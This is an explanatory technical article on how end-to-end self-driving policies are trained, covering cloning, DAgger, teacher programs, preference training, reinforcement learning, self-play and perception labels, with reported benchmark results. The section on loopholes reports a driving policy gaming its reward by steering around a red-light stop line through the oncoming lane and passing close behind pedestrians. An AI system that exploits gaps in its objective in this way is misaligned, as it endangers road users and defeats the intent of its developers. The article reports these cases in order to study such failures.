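Some altered paths take the car into another vehicle or off the road, and the team kept these on purpose. It had added losses that measure how far the car's planned position overlaps with other road users or with anything that isn't road. On real recordings, the collision loss soon stops having any effect, because good drivers don't collide and a network that plans close to their paths has an overlap of zero. The altered paths provide examples with collisions, but the imitation loss on those examples rewards copying the collision, so the team switched the imitation loss off in a random half of the examples.

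The team then tested each version in 20 variations of several situations:

| Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane on a bend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | Hits it about half the time | Never succeeds |
| Altered paths added | Hits it about half the time | Succeeds half the time |
| Penalties added | Hits it about half the time | Succeeds half the time |
| Imitation loss switched off at random | Hits it 10% of the time | Always succeeds |

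Training on new states alone taught the network some recovery but didn't help it handle the parked car. Adding collision penalties didn't help with the parked car either while the opposing imitation loss kept its full weight. The samples are small, and the 10% represents two runs in which the self-driving car may have started too fast to avoid a collision. The final version also sometimes grazed the edge of the road when trying to overtake a slow car.

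On recorded data, the final version matched the human path less closely than plain cloning did, but it drove far better. Waymo also ran it on a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues still didn't consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Labelling the policy's own mistakes

Random shifts cover the area around a recorded path, but a policy's own errors aren't random. DAgger, whose guarantee limits how fast errors grow if an expert can undo them cheaply, uses the states that the policy really reaches. In a real car, the expert's labels can come from human takeovers, a source of recovery data that *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) also lists:

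1. The policy drives while a supervisor watches.
2. The supervisor takes control when the policy makes a mistake.
3. The log from that moment on shows how a person recovers from it.
4. Developers add this part of the log to the training data and retrain the policy.

Takeovers provide no labels for the moments just before the supervisor reacts, when labels would be most useful. If the supervisor needs a second to react at 30 km/h, the car travels about 8 metres without a label, and a small correction in that stretch might have been enough. The log also contains no corrections for mistakes the supervisor didn't notice.

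In simulation, a teacher program that knows the whole scene can label states without this delay. *Lao Siji*, the project whose adapted openpilot policy learned to turn at junctions in the LaWanle study, documents such a teacher in detail. It works from a map:

1. The policy drives through reconstructed streets, and the program keeps the states up to the first serious error.
2. The teacher takes the centre line of the route and shifts it by up to half a metre to match the human driver's position in the lane.
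3. From each state, it computes a smooth curve back to that line that takes 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds. It uses the shortest one that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 metres per second squared.
4. The developers add these curves to the data, retrain from the original openpilot weights and let the new policy drive.

On a straight road, a car that is 1.2 metres off the line and parallel to it can return in two seconds with a peak sideways acceleration of about 1.7 metres per second squared. Returning from 3 metres away in the same time would need a peak of 4.3 metres per second squared, so the teacher would take 2.5 seconds instead.

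Five rounds raised the score on 433 AlpaSim drives from 0.766 to 0.908, with most of the gain in the first two. Leaving the teacher's corrections out of the final training run lowered the score by 0.117. In a separate test, removing randomly shifted demonstrations lowered it by 0.063, even though all of the policy's own states remained in the data. Neither kind of data therefore replaces the other. *Lao Siji* suggests, but does not test, that this is because shifts surround every recorded frame, while a policy's own drives cover only the places where it happened to go.

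The corrections worked only for steering. Drives that ended with the car leaving the road or the route fell from 56 to 16, but at-fault front collisions stayed at 15 and remained between 12 and 18 whatever the developers changed in training. This isn't surprising, because the teacher's targets never slowed the car. Braking came from openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead and a hand-written rule, and without that rule front collisions rose to 76. In 31 of the 35 collisions with known timing, the policy was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds.

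### Guiding rollouts back to the recording

A rollout is a drive in which the policy chooses the actions. Without a teacher program, developers can use the recorded drive itself to label a rollout, but it becomes less useful the further the policy strays from it. One remedy is to keep the rollout close:

1. Start the policy from a recorded moment.
2. At each step, let it propose several likely moves.
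3. Carry out the move that ends nearest to where the human driver was.
4. Train the policy on the resulting drive as if it were a demonstration.

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) describes two methods that keep rollouts near the recorded human drive. The resulting states are ones the policy could plausibly reach, but the human drive still makes sense as a reference. CAT-K works with action tokens, and RoaD extends it to continuous paths.

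Yadav and colleagues left out the guidance. During training, their model follows its own plan for a short time and then learns to rejoin the recorded path from wherever it is. When it replanned every half second, it had 17–35% fewer collisions on three datasets, and 10–67% fewer road departures, than the same design trained in open loop. With a single six-second plan, the two did about equally well because there was no earlier error to recover from.

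They also found that this training can go wrong if the training program traces a late error back through the moves the car has already made. The model can then reduce its loss by changing the earlier plan to make the later one easier, and it learns less about recovering. A model trained this way collided more often when it replanned at intervals other than the one used in training. Blocking the backward trace at each executed move reduced the problem.

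Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, instead made closeness to the recorded drive a reward, which the policy collects at each step:

r = a·exp(−b·d/m) + (1 − a)·exp(−c·|v − v_h|)

Here d is the distance from the human driver's position, m is how far the human moved in that step, v and v_h are the two speeds, and a, b and c are settings. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0. A small network trained with this reward scored 86.5 on a nuPlan test with reactive traffic. The same network scored 32.4 when trained by behaviour cloning.

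The goal is still to match the human, so the improvement should come mainly from training on the policy's own states. But the 54-point gap overstates the benefit of that training, because the cloned network was unusually weak. Its inputs included the car's current speed and steering angle, which make shortcuts easier to learn, and other imitation planners score between 77 and 83 on the same test. When Canevaro and colleagues adapted three existing planner designs to their training method, the scores rose by only 2–7%.

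A recorded drive is also a poor guide to timing. If the policy reaches a junction two seconds late, the human driver has already crossed, and a target based on the human's position pushes the car to go even if the gap in traffic has closed. *Lao Siji* tried the human's pace and path as separate targets in closed loop. Each added at-fault failures and gave no measurable improvement.

### Scores, preference pairs and rewards

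The methods described so far mostly train a policy to follow a reference path. To train it toward a different goal, developers need a way to grade a drive without comparing it to such a path.

They can grade it with rules, such as those in NAVSIM. The planner from *Driving on Registers* proposes many paths for each scene. In training, a program that knows how everyone moved over the next four seconds computes a score for each path, and the network learns to predict that score. On the road, the planner chooses

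y* = argmax v(o, y)

which means the path y, among those proposed for the observation o, with the highest predicted score v. Because such rules can give full marks to both ways around the crate, the planner has no reason to average them. However, the planner can't choose a path it hasn't proposed, and it has no reason to prefer one path over another if the rules ignore the difference.

Some differences are easier to judge than to write down as rules. A preference pair consists of two paths for the same scene, y⁺ and y⁻, of which y⁺ is better. Yang and colleagues give the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers first used for language models:

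L = −ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺|o)/π₀(y⁺|o)) − ln(π(y⁻|o)/π₀(y⁻|o))])

π₀ is the policy before this training, β sets the strength of the update, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the better path and halving that of the worse one reduces the loss to 0.22.

The loss would also be 0.22 if the better path became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both paths less likely. A method called CSN discourages this by adding an ordinary imitation loss.

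Developers can build preference pairs from takeovers, as TakeAD does. A takeover can then provide both a new state and a judgment that the policy's plan was the worse of the two. DriveDPO combines similarity to human driving with a rule-based safety score, so an unsafe path can lose the comparison even if it looks human. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy learns little from a pair unless the two paths differ in something that matters, such as comfort or safety.

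Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it led to a larger total reward than expected. With a term that keeps the policy close to its earlier version, the objective is to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] − λ·D(π, π₀)

where E is the average over many drives, rₜ is the reward at step t, D measures how far π has moved from π₀, and λ sets how much that matters. The discount γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.92 and the policy makes ten decisions a second, a collision counts at 43% of its full penalty one second before impact and at 8% three seconds before. A low discount can therefore teach a policy to brake late.

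Reinforcement learning changes both the states and the objective, so an improvement over cloning doesn't reveal which of them helped.

### Waymo's hardest one per cent

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Waymo and Google, reports an early large comparison that helps separate the two. The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and kept 6.4 million segments for training and 10,000 for testing.

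The researchers also built harder tests, using a classifier trained on human judgments to predict which recordings would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again in simulation. The hardest 1%, drawn from a separate set of recordings, contained 1,200 test segments.

The method maximises the reward plus an imitation term, λ times the average log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded driver's actions. The reward consists of two penalties, one that begins when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle and one that begins when it comes within a metre of the road edge.

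One baseline is MGAIL, a closed-loop imitation method that trains in simulation until a second network can hardly distinguish its driving from human driving. MGAIL thus trains on the states its own driving leads to, but it has no explicit penalty for collisions. All the policies below were trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A failure is any collision or departure from the road.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance compared with human |
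| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's 38% reduction in failures is for the hardest segments, where the rate fell from 4.21% to 2.59%. Across all segments, the combined method did no better than MGAIL and covered less distance, so some of its safety may come from driving less far. The paper reports that a small reward for progress recovered a lot of distance with little harm to safety.

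These figures suggest that training the policy on states it reaches itself helps everywhere, while the penalties help mainly in dangerous situations. The policy trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse than the cloned policy on ordinary driving. It also swerved and braked abruptly, which neither penalty discouraged.

Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of MGAIL and 40 of the combined method. MGAIL clipped objects 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined method. But in 15 of the combined method's failures, another vehicle drove into the car because that vehicle was repeating its recorded movements and could not react. A real driver might have braked, or might have been too surprised to avoid the collision.

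### Learning among copies of itself

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulation. At first they all drive badly. As the policy improves, the surrounding cars drive better too, and the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenes.

Gigaflow, a system Apple researchers presented in 2025, trained on artificial maps without any human driving to copy. Each car received its own random reward weights, so the policy trained among both careful and reckless drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that Gigaflow went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents and scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks. Gigaflow read the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, so these results don't show how well it would drive from camera images.

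A camera policy is too large to learn this way cheaply. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, therefore combined self-play with DAgger in a fast simulator called Gigapixel:

1. Train a small teacher by reinforcement learning in self-play. It reads exact positions instead of images.
2. Let a larger student control every car in a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes.
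3. At each state, copy the simulation and let the teacher drive on from there. Its path becomes the student's target.
4. Pair real photographs with box drawings of the same scenes. Retrain only the perception part, so that a photograph produces the same internal values as its drawing.

In a test with a small network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer simulation steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same score. It did not use human paths as targets, but it still used recorded human driving, because the scenes began from nuPlan recordings, and pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements.

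On HUGSIM, the student scored 38.5 out of 100. The same planner scored 35.7 when trained on human driving, and 38.1 when its developers added simulated recovery data. *Lao Siji* measured an uncertainty of about 3 points for a single HUGSIM run, so the 2.8-point lead is borderline and the 0.4-point lead is too small to distinguish from noise. The difference is clearer for a simpler version of the planner that outputs a single path, which scored 33.2 after self-play and 20.7 after training on human driving.

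Rowe and colleagues also changed the training method within Gigapixel. The simpler version scored 18.6 points with behaviour cloning, 30.1 with DAgger when the student controlled one car, and 33.2 with DAgger in self-play. Most of the improvement came from labels on the student's own states, and filling the road with copies of the student added only about 3 points.

Gigapixel's student scored 21.6 points on HUGSIM's most hostile scenes, where scripted cars try to cause collisions, while the human-trained planner scored 32.5. The human-trained planner tended to outrun these cars, whereas the student yielded and often got stuck. The student's average speed when it collided was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the human-trained planner. Many people would prefer the student's behaviour despite its lower score.

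According to Rowe and colleagues, 38.5 was the best published HUGSIM score when they reported it. In *Lao Siji*'s tests from November 2026, three other policies scored about 46. The two papers' scores aren't fully comparable, though, because the human-trained planner scored 35.7 in Rowe and colleagues' tests and 32 in *Lao Siji*'s.

### Loopholes and simulator errors

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a system like Gigaflow for Tartu, the Estonian city where they want to run a real car. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored only 17–30 on the CARLA benchmarks. The failures are more useful than the scores because the team reviewed the recordings and worked out what had happened.

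The reward penalized crossing a stop line on red, but that line spans only the lane that enters the junction. In about 16% of 110 red-light violations, the policy steered around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. Once someone notices the loophole, it is easy to close with a penalty for being in the junction on red. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues know, its penalty was very similar.

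A reward can also omit a desired behavior. This one penalized hitting pedestrians but gave the car no other reason to yield to them. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of 64 test scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and cut across in front of them in 15%. Passing close behind a person was not penalized if there was no contact, but few pedestrians would consider it good driving.

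Writing the missing rule can be difficult. Sisask and colleagues, for example, haven't found a general way to decide whether a car has yielded at a stop line. Human demonstrations help here because a driver can show how to yield without anyone having to define it.

A policy also learns the simulator's mistakes. Early versions of the Tartu policy took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulated tyres had unlimited grip. The team limited the grip and varied the limit from car to car. It also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without giving the policy these values. Without this variation, the policy made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently. Such variation protects a policy only from simulator errors in the properties that its developers thought to vary.

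A policy can also learn bad habits from replayed traffic. Replayed cars don't react to the car being trained, so one may run into it if it sets off late. If the reward penalises every collision, the policy can learn to treat waiting as dangerous.

Using a teacher doesn't remove these problems, since the student copies whatever the teacher learned. It also doesn't help in states from which the teacher itself can't recover. *Lao Siji*'s map teacher outputs nothing if the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off the reference line, or if the way back would pass an obstacle more closely than the human driver did. In some of these states, the developers used only a penalty of max(0, 0.3 − d), where d is the planned distance in metres to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Training on states with this penalty raised the score of a policy trained without a teacher by 0.111, but made no measurable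 difference once the data included the teacher's curves.

Gigapixel's teacher can react to road users that the student can't see. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this kind of mismatch in CARLA by limiting the information available to their expert.

### Keeping self-play close to human driving

Copies of a policy can also learn habits that work well among themselves but not with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a policy with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Among copies of itself, 1.0% of its drives ended in a collision, while among replayed human drivers it caused a collision in 2.1%. It drove very fast and through narrow gaps because nothing in the reward encouraged patience.

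The team's remedy was to clone a second policy from 30 minutes of human driving and use it as an anchor. Self-play training then includes the penalty

λ Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/π(a))

where q(a) is the probability the anchor gives to action a, and π(a) is the probability the new policy gives to it. Suppose the anchor gives waiting 0.9 and going 0.1. Without the factor λ, the penalty is 0.37 if the new policy gives each option 0.5, and 1.76 if it gives waiting 0.1 and going 0.9.

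With the anchor, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of drives, or 0.6% when the anchor had learned from three hours of driving, compared with 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. The collisions were also milder, with the share involving a speed change above 15 mph falling from 23% to 2%. However, the car left the road more often, in 1.1–1.4% of drives, up from 0.6%. On 200 especially difficult scenes, even the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of drives.

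*SPACeR* (2025) describes a similar method in which a much larger model of human driving provides a reward for human-like behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that the imitation term in an earlier method of this kind ties the policy to recorded driving instead of letting self-play explore beyond it. The results of Cornelisse and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their policies drove much better than the anchors they were trained to stay close to.

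The objection is stronger in situations missing from the recordings. The anchor penalty applies in every state the new policy reaches, including states where the anchor had no training examples and its output may be close to arbitrary. Lu and colleagues' imitation term applies only to recorded states, so the reward has more influence elsewhere. The policy is then freer to find a way out of an emergency, but also to behave in ways other drivers don't expect.

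Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies with replayed human drivers and with simple rule-based ones. They leave open how well the results carry over to real roads, where a person who finds the car's behaviour odd may brake, honk or try to get past it.

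## Deciding what to train from labels and what from demonstrations

If a car keeps clipping parked vans, its policy may need a penalty for contact, or its perception may be putting the vans in the wrong place. To fix perception, a developer can pay for labels to train the layers that process the images, let those layers learn whatever helps to copy the driving, or combine the two. The choice also affects how much an engineer can find out after a crash.

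### Four designs

In the classical design, developers train each module separately, so errors in the plan change only the planner's weights. If the car brakes late because the detector's box around a pedestrian jumps from frame to frame, training the planner can make it less sensitive to the jumps, but it can't make the detector produce steadier boxes.

A second design trains one network on both signals. Wozniak, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PRIX*, write the loss as

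L = λ_plan L_plan + λ_det L_det + λ_sem L_sem

L_plan is the distance from the human path, L_det measures errors in boxes and classes, and L_sem measures errors in a map of features such as drivable areas and lane boundaries. The λs set the weight of each loss. All three losses adjust the layers that process the images. KE:SAI's three-stage recipe also uses both signals, but starts with labels and adds driving later.

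*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two uses of such labels. "Auxiliary supervision" helps the network learn, and developers can remove the box output before deployment. An "auxiliary interface" stays in the car, where engineers can read it. A planner trained on millions of boxes may therefore output none for an investigator to examine.

The third design has no scene labels. The driving loss alone trains the whole network, from the pixels onward, and it provides much less information per frame than labels do. The PRIX planner outputs eight points, each with a position and a heading, so a recorded path gives it 24 numbers to match. A frame with 20 labelled road users gives 20 classes and, at seven numbers per 3D box, another 140 numbers, even if the driver reacted to none of those road users. Developers who leave out labels often compensate by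 starting from a vision model pretrained on a large collection of images.

The fourth design trains perception and driving separately before combining them. One network learns to represent images without any driving labels, and a policy learns to drive by reinforcement learning in a simulator that gives it everyone's exact position. The paths this policy chooses then become the training targets for a camera-based planner built on the image network.

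### Planners trained with and without perception labels

Several teams have trained the same planner both ways. Each row of this table comes from a different test or setup, so only the scores within a row are comparable:

| Planner | Test | Without labels | With labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRIX | NAVSIM, first version | 70.4 | 87.8 |
| TransFuser | NAVSIM, second version | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| TransFuser, aligned with a vision model | NAVSIM, second version | 86.4–89.1 | 88.8–89.3 |
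| DrivoR | NAVSIM, second version, hard scenes | 46.3 | 47.7 |
| LAW | nuScenes, collision rate (lower is better) | 0.30% | 0.19% |

Labels made the largest difference for PRIX. Adding only the box positions to the path loss raised its score to 82.3, and adding only the map raised it to 85.7. The map probably helped more because planners on this benchmark tend to leave the drivable area more often than they collide.

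For TransFuser, an older planner, the difference was only one point. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) then added an extra training signal from large pretrained vision models. During training, the same images go through the planner and a frozen vision model, and an extra loss pulls the planner's internal features towards those of the vision model. The car doesn't need the large model afterwards. With perception labels, the choice among the five vision models tested hardly mattered. Without labels, the planner did almost as well with the best vision model (89.1, against 89.3 with labels), but scored only 86.4 with the worst.

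Labels therefore mainly made up for a poorly chosen vision model. When the team used a vision model with random weights as a control, TransFuser's score fell by 1.6 points, so the gain depended on what the vision models had learned. DiffusionDrive, a newer planner, scored 92.3 when trained without labels and between 91.3 and 91.9 with them, depending on the vision model.

Labels can still help a planner that does well without them. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, used perception models only as teachers during training. One method pulls the network's summaries of two scenes closer together if the detected objects, the route and the driven path are similar, even if the streets look different. It raised DrivoR's average score over five training runs from 46.3 to 47.7. Another removes information about sky, vegetation and buildings from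 the image features. It improved all six planners in the study by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

The second method is also an example of how labels fix in advance what a network represents. Its list of things to ignore includes vegetation, which would cover a large branch lying in the lane. The planner might still learn to avoid the branch from human driving, but the extra losses would make that harder.

The LAW figures come from *World4Drive* (2025), which also reports that LAW's average path error rose from 0.49 to 0.61 metres without labels. World4Drive's own planner, which needs no human perception labels, had 47% fewer collisions than the label-free LAW and slightly fewer than the labelled version.

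Path error can also hide the value of perception. *MAP* (2025) reports that switching off the outputs of some perception modules in an existing planner barely changed its results. The paper's own planner, which dropped the tracking, motion-prediction and occupancy modules, did well on path error but relatively badly on collisions. The paper gives the missing modules as the likely main reason for the collision results.

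On the first version of NAVSIM, the planner that Löwens and colleagues ran without live cameras outscored PRIX trained with all its labels. NAVSIM scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a planner perceives other road users. They do show that good pretrained image features can replace much of what planners used to learn from labels, at least for planning a few seconds of ordinary driving.

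### DrivoR: scores instead of boxes

DrivoR, a planner that Kirby and colleagues at Valeo trained without any loss on 3D boxes, picks the path with the best predicted score. Images from four cameras go through DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels, and the network condenses each image into 16 vectors called registers. One part of the planner uses the 64 registers to propose 64 paths. Another part predicts six scores for each path, including collision avoidance, staying in the drivable area, comfort and progress.

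DrivoR still copies human driving, but the imitation loss applies only to the proposal closest to the human path:

L = min over i of ‖τᵢ − τ̂‖₁

where τᵢ is the i-th proposal and τ̂ is the human path. Suppose two proposals pass the crate from the earlier example, one on the left and one on the right, and the recorded driver went right. Training improves the right-hand proposal and leaves the other alone, so the planner keeps both options. With a single proposal, DrivoR scored 80.1 on NAVSIM's validation scenes. With 64, it scored 90.0.

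Labels still affect training through the scores. Errors in the predicted scores train the image layers, but Kirby and colleagues block them from changing the part that proposes paths. Without this block, the planner scored 86.8.

Pretraining the image layers mattered far more. The model scored 70.1 when these layers started from random weights, 87.5 when they were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday images, and 90.0 with DINOv2. DINOv2's gain of about 20 points over random weights is roughly as large as PRIX's gain from all its perception labels.

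Developers can also change the weight of each of the six scores without retraining, for example to make the car more cautious. The scores also give some help with diagnosis. A low collision score means that the planner rated a path as dangerous, but it doesn't identify the object that the car might hit.

Condensing each image into 16 vectors barely lowered DrivoR's average score, which was 90.2 with all the image features kept. But an average is a poor measure of whether condensing loses small, rare details, such as a pair of feet under a van. *GGDriver* (2026), another planner trained without perception labels, processes the full-resolution image again along each candidate path before scoring that path.

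### DriveZero: perception and action learned separately

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* is an example of the fourth design. Its image network learns to reproduce the internal features of four existing vision models, which together cover spatial structure, the general meaning of an image, object boundaries and depth. This training needed no driving labels, so Xiaomi could mix general web images with driving footage.

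The driving teacher is a small policy with 5.7 million weights. It trained for about 21 hours on 96 processors, in simulated worlds built from 922,703 recorded scenes. For each recorded frame, Xiaomi then started the teacher from the exact positions in the log and trained the camera-based planner to produce the teacher's path from the images. Like DrivoR, the planner proposes 64 paths and predicts six scores for each.

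Xiaomi compared three sources of target paths, keeping the rest of the training the same:

| Target paths | NAVSIM score |
| --- | --- |
| Human driving | 93.92 |
| The teacher's driving | 93.61 |
| The teacher's driving, with varied goals | 94.41 |

The teacher's paths alone were slightly worse targets than human ones. The improvement came from varying the goal. The teacher can generate a path for the same scene with the route going left instead of straight on, but the log contains only what the human driver did on the actual route. The gain over human paths is half a point, so the experiment is worth repeating over several training runs.

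The full-sized planner scored 94.8, the same as the human driver. It made more progress (93.1 against 87.5), which offset a slightly worse collision score (99.0 against 100) and more close calls, though few passengers would think the extra progress made up for the added risk. The planner had also learned to predict the benchmark's scoring rules, which the human drivers were not trying to satisfy.

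*DriveZero* has "beyond human demonstrations" in its title, and its planner is trained without human paths as targets, but the training still depends on human driving and labels. Human driving supplies the scenes, and the teacher's training goals are places the recorded driver went on to reach. The simulated worlds and the target scores both require labels for the positions of other road users and a map.

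Xiaomi has tested the teacher policy in real traffic on a small fleet. In these tests, the policy gets its information about the car's surroundings from separate detection and mapping modules, so the tested system is close to the classical design, with a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

The camera-based planner was trained only on recorded frames, so it never practised recovering from its own mistakes. It scored 39.4 on the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes outside the usual driving data raised this to 46.6, but raised the NAVSIM score by only half a point.

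### Using labelled outputs to locate a failure

If a network outputs objects in a readable form, engineers can connect a different planner to it and see what changes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) does this with UniAD, an end-to-end model with separate outputs for objects, their predicted movements and the road. The paper keeps UniAD's perception unchanged and replaces its learned planner with 16 textbook planners, which search for a path and choose a speed by hand-written criteria.

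Nine of the 16 textbook planners drove better than UniAD's planner on HUGSIM, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. In one scene, UniAD detects a car standing 20 metres ahead, but its planner keeps going and hits the car after four seconds. A textbook planner given the same detection steers around the car. Across 80 scenes with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the best textbook planner hit it in 13.

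A learned planner might not use a detected object's box, even when the box is correct. UniAD's planner takes the network's internal features as input, and its training didn't impose a strict rule to avoid every detected object.

UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so perception, planning or both could be at fault. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner avoided a collision but didn't finish the route.

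Swapping the planner thus located the fault in only 17% of the crashes. Even in those 31 runs, the two planners soon put the car in different places, so the cameras didn't record the same images throughout. The test therefore shows only that UniAD's perception was good enough for some planner to avoid a crash. Running the textbook planners on the simulator's true object positions would help locate the fault in the other 131 crashes, and Look lists this as future work.

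The same experiment also shows that a planner relying on labelled outputs is limited by their errors and gaps. UniAD failed to predict when cars would suddenly steer at the test car, and in those scenes the textbook planner did no better than the learned one. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's road map often lacked the branch it needed to take.

### Driving that nobody has written down

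The case for demonstrations is strongest for behaviour that people recognise but struggle to specify. A driver who sees a ball roll out from behind a van slows down before any child appears. An annotator can label the ball, but the right speed depends on the street, the time of day and how well the driver can see past the van. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that engineers can spend years adding rules for rare situations that people handle intuitively.

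The survey of planning-oriented systems calls behaviour cloning "necessary but insufficient". It warns that good driving doesn't automatically make good demonstrations, a problem Pomerleau had already noticed with ALVINN.

It's also harder to find out why a cloned policy did something. If it slows beside the van, engineers can change one part of the image at a time and see whether the plan changes, but they have to guess which part to change. If a detector outputs "ball" with a confidence of 0.8, they can start by investigating that detection.

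Some developers have the network explain its decisions in words. This helps only if the explanation names what caused the decision. A network can learn to write "slowing for a ball" because annotators wrote that about similar scenes, while its plan depends on a parked van. A simple test would be to remove the ball from the image, because if the car still slows, the explanation was wrong.

### What the companies describe

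The following are the companies' own accounts, and they come without measurements that would allow a comparison of the designs.

Waymo wrote in August 2026 that it prefers fewer, larger models. It calls the industry's early collections of small modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, "modular spaghetti" and says they become impossible to maintain at scale. It argues that larger models can learn from the data what is relevant instead of relying on engineers' assumptions. Advocates of end-to-end learning make much the same argument.

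Waymo rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering commands, because the network's decisions would be hard to understand. It has added what it calls an independent validation layer in the car, a second AI-based system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block one that risks a collision.

As with a backup lidar detector, the layer adds much less protection if it misses the same objects as the main system. Suppose the main system proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours and the layer misses 1% of such paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in 100,000 hours. If half of the dangerous paths instead come from objects that both miss, one gets through about once in 2,000 hours. Waymo said in its 2025 description that the main model's object outputs help with the check, so some shared failures seem possible.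 Waymo hasn't said how often the layer blocks a path or how often it fails to block a dangerous one.

NVIDIA runs a conventional planner alongside a learned reasoning planner, according to NVIDIA's Matt Cragun in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry summit in Japan. Each planner produces a path, and an arbitration layer compares the two paths in real time and selects one. The learned planner comes from a model with 34 billion weights, which NVIDIA shrinks to about 2 billion for use in the car.

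With two planners, the car has an alternative ready when one path looks dangerous. But the arbitration layer has to choose the better path, which is hardest when the planners disagree about what is there. If the learned planner brakes for something the conventional detector doesn't report, it may have detected a real hazard or reacted to a shadow. If the layer always chose the more cautious path, the car would make every needless stop that either planner proposed.

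Turing, a Japanese developer, relies mainly on end-to-end learning. At the same summit, its chief technology officer, Yu Yamaguchi, described a minivan in which a single model uses images from seven cameras to predict a path and control the vehicle. Turing argues that such a model can handle places it wasn't specially prepared for. Yamaguchi showed videos of driving in Tokyo without human intervention and on snowy roads in Nagano. Because the company chose the videos, they show that such drives are possible but not how often they fail. Yamaguchi also said that Turing develops and tests more than 200 models a month.

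Yamaguchi also named pedestrians coming out of blind alleys as a difficult problem. In response, Turing is adding logic that infers what might be hidden from the cameras. Although the company is committed to a single model, it also sees language as an important intermediate representation that people can read and that could help the system explain its decisions.

Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one neural network. At the Japanese summit, a PwC consultant said that most developers now use both rules for safety limits and learned models to judge situations.

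### Choosing a signal for each function

A developer can choose the training signal separately for each function. Traffic lights are a good candidate for labels even in a system that otherwise learns from driving. Recorded drivers often stop behind a car that has already stopped, so a policy can copy them without responding to the light. The policies that Gao and colleagues checked often ran red lights.

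Speed is harder to assign to either labels or demonstrations. Demonstrations teach a policy how fast people drive past a school, but because of the current-speed shortcut, the policy also needs a signal that penalises close calls.

| Function | Suitable training signal | Reason | How failure would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting objects | Labelled boxes and classes, on top of pretrained image features | Whether a person is there is a fact that others can check | Low recall for a class or distance; people missed from first frame to last |
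| Reading signals | Labels for each light's colour and the lanes it controls | Copying drivers doesn't require reading the light | Wrong colour in the output; running a red light when no car ahead has stopped |
| Predicting others | Tracks of how road users really moved | The recording already contains the answer | Forecasts that miss sudden turns or reactions to the car |
| Choosing a path | Demonstrations, then scores or corrections for the policy's own paths | Several paths can be right, and good drivers rarely show recoveries | Leaving the road or missing a turn in closed loop |
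| Choosing a speed | Demonstrations, plus penalties for collisions and close calls | People show suitable caution, but logs contain few emergencies | Late braking, needless stops or failure to set off |
| Obeying a rule | A written rule used as a penalty and as a check in the car, with labels for the signs and lines it refers to; demonstrations where the rule is hard to define, as with yielding | Drivers break rules, and a policy copies them | Violations per opportunity; loopholes such as steering around a stop line |

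## Setting and revising the conditions in which the system may drive

A self-driving system will drive well in some conditions and badly in others, whatever mix of labels and demonstrations it is trained on. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which the developer says the system is designed to drive. The validity range is the set of conditions for which there is evidence that the system performs as required, and it can be much narrower than the operational design domain.

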